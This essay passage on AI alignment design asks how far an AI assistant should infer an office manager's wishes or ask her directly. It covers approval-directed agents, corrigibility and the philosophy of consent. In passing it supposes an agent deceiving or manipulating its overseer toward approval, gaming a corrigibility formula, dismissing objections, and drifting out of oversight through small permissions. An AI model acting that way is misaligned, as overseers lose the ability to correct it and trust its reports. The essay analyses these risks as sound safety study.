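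Her judgement may also be unreliable when nobody has tried to influence it. People's values develop in response to the situations they meet, so their reactions to something entirely new may not be a good guide to what they care about. Suppose the servant offers to build a program from the notes that would answer questions as her former colleague would have. She knows how she feels about old files and about old friends, but she has never had to judge something that is partly both. She could answer sincerely and a week later not understand why she gave that answer. A very capable servant could give her many such choices a day.

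### Approval-directed agents

Christiano has proposed a design that lets the AI predict a person's judgments and tries to make this safe. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent isn't supposed to maximize its future ratings. A plan to deceive the overseer might win his approval later, but he would rate it badly if he considered it now, so the agent rejects it.

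The agent acts only on plans that look good both to itself and to its overseer, so the less able of the two limits its decisions. Christiano answers that the agent can forecast the judgment of an overseer more able than the real one. This overseer can spend hours on a choice that takes the agent a fraction of a second, and she can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Christiano expects mild consequences if the real overseer makes a mistake in setting this up. Careless ratings would produce an agent that puts little effort into its task, rather than one that pursues the wrong goal with all its ability.

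The overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, and the designer of a servant that asks questions has to specify the same thing. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent crosses. If she gives 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.995, and the agent takes it.

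The design openly idealizes the overseer. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes the rating as the one the operator would give "upon reflection", and notes that a formal version must define that phrase. Christiano prefers a few hours of reflection at an ordinary desk to a very long time, because a person who thought for years might stop caring about the real world or come to believe it was a simulation. That is a good reason to choose hours, but choosing how long the overseer reflects is the kind of decision the designer faced when she considered giving the manager a week to think about the notes.

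*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) accepts the basic idea but rejects IDA, Christiano's method for training such agents in stages. It raises two difficulties for a very capable agent. First, the agent would need billions or trillions of ratings, so a trained substitute would have to stand in for the overseer, and nobody knows what happens where the substitute differs from the person. Second, the overseer may not understand the agent's plan. For example, the agent might plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an invented phrase that means nothing to an overseer today. A commenter suggests rewarding the agent for explanations the simulated overseer can understand, but the outcome would then again depend on a summary.

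The essay's defence of the idea comes from human psychology. Someone who takes pride in being honest, and admires a person who values honesty, doesn't want to win that person's approval by a trick, even one sure to succeed. The thought of what the admired person would say is enough to deter them. This suggests that a capable mind can work this way, although the author says he has no plan for building an AI that does. Another commenter asks what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. In the manager's case, the obvious correction is to consult her, at least sometimes.

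### Requiring a real answer

A designer can forbid the servant to take certain actions until the manager has said yes, however sure it is about what she would say. Christiano recommends something similar for high-stakes decisions. As Arbital explains, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult the real person even when it correctly knows what she wants, so that it also consults her when it only thinks it knows.

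The rule changes the servant's behaviour over a wide range of decisions. If asking a question loses 5 points, a servant that is 99.9% sure would ask without the rule only when the wrong action was at least 5,000 points worse than the right one. When the difference is smaller, the servant would calculate that following the rule loses up to 5 points each time. The designer can accept this loss because the servant's 99.9% estimate may be wrong, and because the manager has authority over her own records. Neither reason depends on what she would want if she were wiser, so the rule itself does not idealize her wishes.

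It also restores the second premise of the escape argument for the actions it covers, since the servant no longer acts on answers nobody gave. But the servant still has to decide what an answer permits. Suppose the manager lets it delete "the project notes", and it then finds a recording of the meeting they summarize. If it counts the recording as part of the notes, it is relying on a forecast again. If it asks about every file separately, a company with 30,000 copies of the servant won't have enough people to answer. Standing permissions reduce the number of questions, but each permission has to apply to cases the manager didn't have in mind when she gave it.

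Requiring approval can even make influence a bigger problem, because a servant that wants its plan to go ahead has a reason to push the manager toward a yes. The company can restrict how the servant asks by limiting message length, fixing some of the wording, or having a second servant present the objections. It also needs to limit which actions require approval, because a manager who sees hundreds of requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. The servant would then have her real approval but learn little from it about what she wants.

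### Narrow tasks

Another approach is to build a servant that can do only limited tasks. Arbital distinguishes three kinds. An oracle only answers questions, perhaps from a restricted set. A known-algorithm AI changes itself little or not at all, so people still know roughly how it works. A behaviorist genie hardly models human minds.

A behaviorist genie has little understanding of the manager, so it would be bad at predicting her answers and probably bad at persuading her. For the same reason, it can't tell which of its 40,000 changes she would mind, so its designers have to give it a list. An oracle leaves every action to her, but its answers can still change her mind, and if she can't follow the subject, she has to rely on the information it selects.

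Narrow tasks also have to add up to a useful job. A reviewer of Harms's work on correctable AI sees hints that software development is moving toward teams of Claude instances that each do something relatively simple. In the office, one copy could list every file that nobody has opened for three years, and another could delete the files on the list. Both tasks are clear and easy to check, but together they would destroy the contracts. Whoever divided the work decided that "old" meant unopened. If a more capable servant divides it, that servant makes the choices about the manager's meaning that the narrow design was supposed to avoid.

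### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes giving an AI the single overriding objective of empowering the people it serves to guide, correct and control it. An AI is corrigible if people can easily correct it. This servant defers to the manager because its objective is to empower her, not because it is trying to find out what she wants, so learning what she wants gives it no reason to stop. It also has no other basic goal, such as clearing the folder, that being switched off would keep it from achieving.

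*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) argues that corrigibility is a simpler target than human values and that missing it slightly may be less dangerous. An almost corrigible AI would tend to help its developers fix its remaining faults, while an AI with slightly wrong values would tend to protect those values. Harms accepts that a corrigible AI is very vulnerable to misuse. If its principal ordered a biological weapon, it would check several times that the principal understood the consequences, and then obey. This is a very serious drawback, but it also shows how little the design idealizes what people want, because the AI never replaces the principal's decision with a better one.

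The difficulty returns in a narrower form. Harms regards manipulation as the hard part of corrigibility, and the records plan shows why. The manager would have less control if the servant sent her all 40,000 changes than if it sent a good one-page summary. So a servant that aims to keep her in control has to select the facts that bear on what she cares about. It needs to know less because it doesn't have to work out how the records ought to be arranged. But it has to judge which facts would help her decide and which would push her towards a decision, and it may be far better than she is at telling these apart.

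Harms tried to define the goal with a formula that measured how much better things go for people when their actions express their values than when they don't. He later found that an agent could score well on it by making the world as bad as possible whenever the principal's actions matched their actual values, which is nearly always. He has withdrawn the formula but still prefers the goal to the alternatives. He also thinks he made gradual improvement towards corrigibility sound easier than it is likely to be. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, essentially no experiments had tested the proposal.

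### Relying on a gradual rise in capability

Herd relies on AI abilities growing slowly enough for people to catch misunderstandings. There is some evidence that trust grows in small steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that existing ones could already work more independently than people let them.

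A smooth rise can still be fast. If an increase from 25 minutes to 45 in three months continued at the same rate, it would be more than tenfold in a year. It is also hard to say what people would notice when the manager's answers stopped mattering, because a servant that forecasts her answers wrongly looks just like one that forecasts them correctly until someone needs a missing file. Herd would have her ask the servant how it interprets her instructions, but if she can't check the explanation, she is relying on the servant to report whether it still needs supervision.

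A company could instead decide in advance to track how often the manager's real answers match the servant's forecasts in a random sample, how many planted flaws she catches in the plans she reviews, and how often a second summary changes her decision. If any of these figures crossed a fixed limit, the company would reduce what the servant may do without her. It would need to start while she can still follow most of the servant's plans, because only someone who understands a plan well can plant a realistic flaw in it.

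## Whether idealizing less is a real gain

Literal servants, servants that ask and servants that stay uncertain all depend on some choices about what the manager would want under better conditions, but a designer may still hope to make fewer of these choices. Under minimal extrapolation, the servant acts on what the manager has said, including her answers to its questions. Where it has to guess, it guesses what she would say if asked now rather than after a week's thought. Supporters of this approach can argue that a real answer has an authority that an imagined one lacks, that a guess about what she would say now has a more definite right answer than a guess about what she would say after long reflection, and that people can correct mistaken answers more easily than mistaken extrapolations.

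### The authority of an actual answer

The philosopher John Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A contract can fairly bind someone who misjudged their own interests when they signed it, but not someone who only would have signed it. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't give anyone the right to make him sell it for that price on Wednesday.

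The same is true of the manager's answers. If she tells the servant to send her former colleague's project notes to the client, the servant has her permission, even if sending them is unwise. But suppose the servant only predicts that she would have agreed on Monday, and on Tuesday she learns that the client is suing the firm. The prediction doesn't give the servant permission to send the notes on Wednesday.

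Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. He was inclined to agree at the time, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a wider role for imagined consent. He considers the objection that imagined consent adds no reason of its own. If a patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already seems to be the doctor's reason to treat her. Enoch answers that she might agree because she fears death, feels a duty to her family, or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needn't know which. The fact that she would agree, whatever her reason, may be what makes the transfusion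 permissible.

To find out when imagined consent can replace real consent, Enoch asks why real consent matters. Sometimes it matters because a person should have the final say, which he calls sovereignty. If he asks his daughter for the salt and she refuses out of concern for his health, she overrides his sovereignty, even though salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments. Sometimes consent matters because people should be able to live by the commitments they identify with, which he calls non-alienation. Imagined consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. Enoch tests this distinction on five patients who need blood.

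| Patient | What counts against the transfusion | Concern at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | Nothing | Neither |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles, would refuse | A fear he regards as alien to himself | Neither, to any serious degree |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist, would refuse | A religious commitment central to her life | Non-alienation |
| Conscious, refuses from fear of needles | His refusal | Sovereignty |
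| Conscious Christian Scientist, refuses | Her refusal and her commitment | Both |

Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the first two patients and is unsure about the others. The second patient is a problem for minimal extrapolation because he would refuse treatment if someone could ask him, so a servant that acted on its best guess of his answer would let him die. To reach Enoch's verdict, the servant has to idealize him more, by disregarding a fear that he himself disowns.

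A servant that asks the manager has a milder version of this problem. Suppose she promised her colleague that she would keep his notes, but she is in a hurry and says "delete them". She has made the decision herself, but it conflicts with her promise, which matters more to her than a tidy folder. The servant can mention the promise, but it should delete the notes if she still wants them gone. Yudkowsky would agree where one person is helping another. He writes "that settles it" of the point when his character Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

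Yudkowsky doesn't extend this to very powerful servants. He imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous but, when Fred orders it to stop arguing, grants the wish, which kills him. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. The authority of a person's answer is a good reason to let them make ordinary mistakes about their own files, but a weaker reason to build something that will carry out any mistake, however serious.

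It is also unclear how much authority an answer has when the person doesn't know the facts. In one of Enoch's examples, someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a bystander can't warn them because they share no language. It seems permissible for the bystander to hold them back. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a decision less autonomous. If he is right, the manager decides autonomously when she approves clearing a folder whose contracts she has forgotten. A designer who wants the servant to mention the contracts then needs a justification other than her autonomy, such as the manager's interest in keeping them.

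### Short and long counterfactuals

Yudkowsky asks which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. To answer, we change only one of Fred's beliefs. Yudkowsky also asks what program Fred would write for a friendly AI, and answering that requires changing much more. In the second case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI. He would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and he might also need to become smarter. Yudkowsky expects that this education could go in different ways and that the resulting Freds would probably write different programs. He doubts that today's Fred would recognize any of them.

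A longer extrapolation can give the designer's choices more chances to change the result. Suppose the designer must settle 50 details, such as which book Fred reads first, and each has a 95% chance of leaving the final answer unchanged. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the details changes the answer is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With one detail, it is 95%. This assumes that once the different versions of Fred diverge, they never later reach the same answer. In some subjects they would, since students who learn mathematics in different orders still agree about which numbers are prime. The two sides dispute whether the different Freds would also come to agree about how to live.

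But a long extrapolation can have a definite answer. Fred has never seen a paperclip or heard of the solar system, yet Yudkowsky is confident that Fred wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, and it is hard to think of an education that would change Fred's mind. Even a short extrapolation can lack a definite answer, as when the manager would approve deleting the notes under one wording and refuse under another. An answer is less definite the more it depends on details that nobody has settled, and long extrapolations usually leave more of them open.

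A designer could therefore have the servant vary the details and see whether the manager's imagined answer changes. If she would keep the contracts under every wording that mentions them, the servant can be fairly confident. If her imagined answers about the notes vary, it should ask her or leave the notes alone. This test would allow some long extrapolations, mostly about what people would refuse. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our extrapolated selves, in a future too distant for us to picture, would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He suggests that this is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, though it may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake.

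A definite answer may still be bad, as when the manager approves deleting everything more than two years old and loses the contracts. The better reason to prefer the short question is that she is there to answer it, so the servant can check its guess against what she says a minute later. It can't check a guess about what Fred would say after ten years of studying AI, because there is no such Fred to ask.

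### Correcting mistakes

When the manager gives a wrong answer, she can often see the result and change her mind. If the servant has moved the notes to a recycle bin, she can have them back. If the servant instead wrongly extrapolates what a wiser version of her would want, the mistake is harder to correct. The servant will expect the actual manager to object to some of its decisions, so it may dismiss her objection as one she would drop on reflection.

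This could make a less accurate servant the better choice. Suppose a wrong decision loses 5 points if she corrects it in time and 40 if she doesn't. One servant follows her answers and is wrong 10% of the time, but she corrects 80% of its mistakes. Another extrapolates and is wrong only 5% of the time, but she corrects just 20% of its mistakes because they are harder to recognize and it resists her complaints.

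| Servant | Average loss when she can reverse a decision | Average loss when she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her answers | 10% × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40) = 1.2 | 10% × 40 = 4 |
| Extrapolates | 5% × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 40) = 1.65 | 5% × 40 = 2 |

The servant that extrapolates has the advantage when decisions are irreversible. Irreversible decisions include deleting the only copy of something and sending the notes to the client, who can't forget what they say. They also include decisions that leave the manager unable to object later, such as giving the servant control of her access to the folder. In these cases, her answers are no safer to follow than a good extrapolation, and they may be worse.

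Nobody can measure the 5%. A researcher can count how often the manager regrets her answers, but can't observe what she would have wanted after years of improvement. The designer would be relying on the extrapolation where a mistake does the most damage and its accuracy is hardest to check.

A defender of extrapolation could object that the first column measures how willing a servant is to undo things, not how far it extrapolates. A servant could predict what the manager would want after a year's reflection, show her the result, and reverse it whenever she told it to. The objection is fair, but such a servant lets the manager's current instructions override its prediction, which is most of what supporters of minimal extrapolation want.

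For irreversible acts, a designer could combine the two by using the extrapolation to raise objections but never to authorize an act. The servant would delete a sole copy only if the manager had said yes and it predicted no later regret. With two options and independent errors at the rates above, her answer and the prediction would both be wrong in 0.5% of cases and would disagree in 14%. When they disagreed, the servant would go back to her and explain its doubt. The real figures would be worse, because she and the servant may both have overlooked the same file. This design still idealizes her, but its predictions about an improved manager can only delay a decision that the real manager has to make.

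### A drunk order, and Ulysses at the mast

Minimal extrapolation has more trouble with people whose present wishes seem a poor guide to what they want. The social theorist Jon Elster has written about several such cases. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster distinguishes a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. The thin theory takes a person's preferences and available options as given, while the broad theory also covers whether the person's beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. A minimal servant works with something like the thin theory, but in hard cases its designer is tempted to add part of the broad one.

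Suppose the manager argues with her former colleague at an office party. At one in the morning, drunk, she messages the servant: "Delete everything he left us." A servant that follows her latest words will destroy the notes, but one that ignores everything she says when drunk will also ignore a request to call her a taxi.

A rule about reversibility handles both messages. The servant could call a taxi at once but hold every permanent deletion until she confirms it the next day, no matter who orders it or what state they are in. The servant then wouldn't have to detect drunkenness or decide how much it matters. The rule would inconvenience a sober manager who must erase a customer's records by midnight to meet a legal deadline, but she could arrange an exception beforehand.

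Delay isn't always possible. If she accepts an offer for the firm's van that expires at two in the morning, the servant has to decide whether her acceptance counts. It could ask only whether she can understand the question and the consequences of her answer. That is a much lower standard than asking what she would choose at her best, and it has some support in ordinary opinion. The abstract of a University of Oxford talk, *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, reports studies in which people counted consent as valid if the person was capable of making decisions, even when the decision was irrational or inauthentic.

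A designer can defend this threshold without imagining a wiser manager, because someone who can't follow a question hasn't really answered it. But the threshold still sets a standard for the conditions under which the manager chooses. A mildly drunk manager who understands the offer meets that standard and may regret the sale in the morning. To protect her too, the designer would have to raise the standard, and would naturally justify this by what she would want when sober.

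Ulysses dealt with a similar problem in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, then plugs their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he signals for them to untie him, and they tighten the ropes.

A servant can keep Ulysses tied to the mast, as his crew did, without a theory of good conditions for choice, because he has told it which of his later orders to ignore and for how long. It only needs a rule that lets some earlier instructions override later ones. A servant that always followed the latest instruction would take him to the Sirens. If Ulysses had given no instructions beforehand, a minimal servant would have to refuse on the grounds that the act was dangerous and irreversible, and Ulysses might reply that he had accepted the risk.

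The rule also has to say which earlier instructions can bind. Suppose the drunk manager adds, "And ignore me if I change my mind tomorrow." If the servant knows only which instruction came first, it has no reason to treat her differently from Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. A designer could require that a binding instruction have an end date, only forbid actions, and be given on two separate days. The drunk manager's instruction fails all three requirements, while Ulysses's would pass if he had planned early enough to repeat it on a second day. These requirements don't mention alcohol or reflection, but a designer asked to justify the second day would probably say that people who repeat a request have had time to think about it.

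### Preferences adapted to deprivation

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition), uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences people form this way, by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since it no longer wants them. But the fox stopped wanting them because it couldn't have them, so its indifference is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

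Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, gives more serious examples from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't complain, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards, they said the biggest change was that they were cleaner, and they protested to the local government for clean water and electricity.

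She also reports a survey, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen, that was taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows tended to be worse nourished and in poorer health. A servant that allocated doctors by asking people how they felt would have sent nearly all the doctors to the men.

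According to Nussbaum, Elster accepts preferences that people have changed to suit their circumstances if the change came from learning, from deliberately shaping their character, or from limiting their options in advance, as Ulysses did. He distrusts changes that happen without a person's control or awareness. Nussbaum objects that many harmless changes also happen this way. Children who want to fly like birds usually stop wanting it, and a short adult gives up hope of becoming a basketball star. They are probably better off, though they too stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it. Nussbaum argues that to distinguish these cases from Jayamma's, Elster needs an account of what people have a right to expect, such as fair pay.

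Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the adaptive preferences that philosophers dismiss as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. A minimal servant can't tell which preferences he is right about by looking only at what people say they want, because a contented person without clean water may give the same answer as a contented person who has it.

The servant might do better by offering a real alternative. "Are you satisfied with your water?" may get a yes from a woman who has never known anything better. "The district can install a clean supply next month. Would you like it?" changes her options but not her character, so it involves very little idealization. If she says yes, the servant can act on her actual answer. But no servant can offer everything, and it has a reason to choose clean water over basketball lessons as the first option to mention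 only if water matters more to a good life. Nussbaum openly lists the things she thinks a good life requires, and says that the government programme also relied on an idea of what people need to live well.

Her list still leaves a lot to the women themselves, because she wants governments to make these things available and let people decide whether to use them. She also takes it seriously that the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back. Their actual approval is better evidence than a prediction that they would approve, though it isn't conclusive, since people can also come to approve of harmful influences. Her argument concerns the basic principles of a constitution, and she allows that preferences may be a valuable guide elsewhere. A designer can therefore accept her view of the village and still let an office manager decide what to do with her own files.

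### Drift through many small steps

A servant that extrapolates very little can still change an arrangement greatly through a series of small questions. Suppose the manager starts the year by reviewing every proposed deletion, 1,000 files a week. Every two weeks, the servant picks the tenth of the files she still reviews that it is surest about, and asks whether it may delete files like these without showing her. Each change is small and she knows of no mistakes the servant has made, so she agrees. After 20 such questions, she sees about 122 of every 1,000 files (1,000 × 0.9²⁰). The servant deletes the rest, nearly nine files in ten, without showing them to her, which she would have refused outright in January.

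Each of her answers was real, and the servant may have asked every question fairly. But she compared each proposal only with the previous arrangement, never with January's. In *Big Decisions* (published online in 2017), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that decision theory suits ordinary, middle-sized decisions and may not apply to very small or very large ones. Through drift, small decisions can add up to a large one that nobody ever considers.

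If the servant had instead predicted in January that the manager would be comfortable with 122 files by the autumn, and had cut the list at once, she would have noticed in the first week. The error in one large extrapolation is therefore easier to detect than drift, provided that she can see the result. But drift is easier to trace afterwards, because the servant's record of 20 questions and answers lets her find the point where she went too far and return to it. A large extrapolation leaves only a prediction about her future self. If it goes far enough, even seeing the result doesn't help her, because she can tell that it is strange but not whether it is wrong.

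A designer can make drift easier to notice by having the servant regularly compare the present arrangement with the original. It could tell her, "In January you checked 1,000 files a week, and now you check 122. Do you want to keep it this way?" She could also write down in January what she would refuse to allow, and have the servant remind her before it does any of those things.

The comparison shows how much she has changed but not whether she should have. She may have learned that the servant is reliable, or she may have just got used to not checking on it. The women in Andhra Pradesh also ended up making demands they would not have made at the start, and Nussbaum counts this as progress. A post on Oxford University Press's blog describes a similar puzzle about adopting a child. Becoming a parent may lead someone to value parenthood more than they did when they applied, so it isn't clear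 whether their earlier or later values should guide the decision.

If the servant always sides with January's manager, she can never learn anything she would have rejected then, but if it always sides with the present manager, it will accept any drift in her views. A minimal design would let the present manager decide after seeing the comparison, since only she can still answer. But she may approve of the change only because she has grown used to it, and by then the servant may have deleted most of the files that could have changed her mind. The servant should therefore archive unlisted files until she has made the comparison, even if this takes up some of the space she wanted to free.
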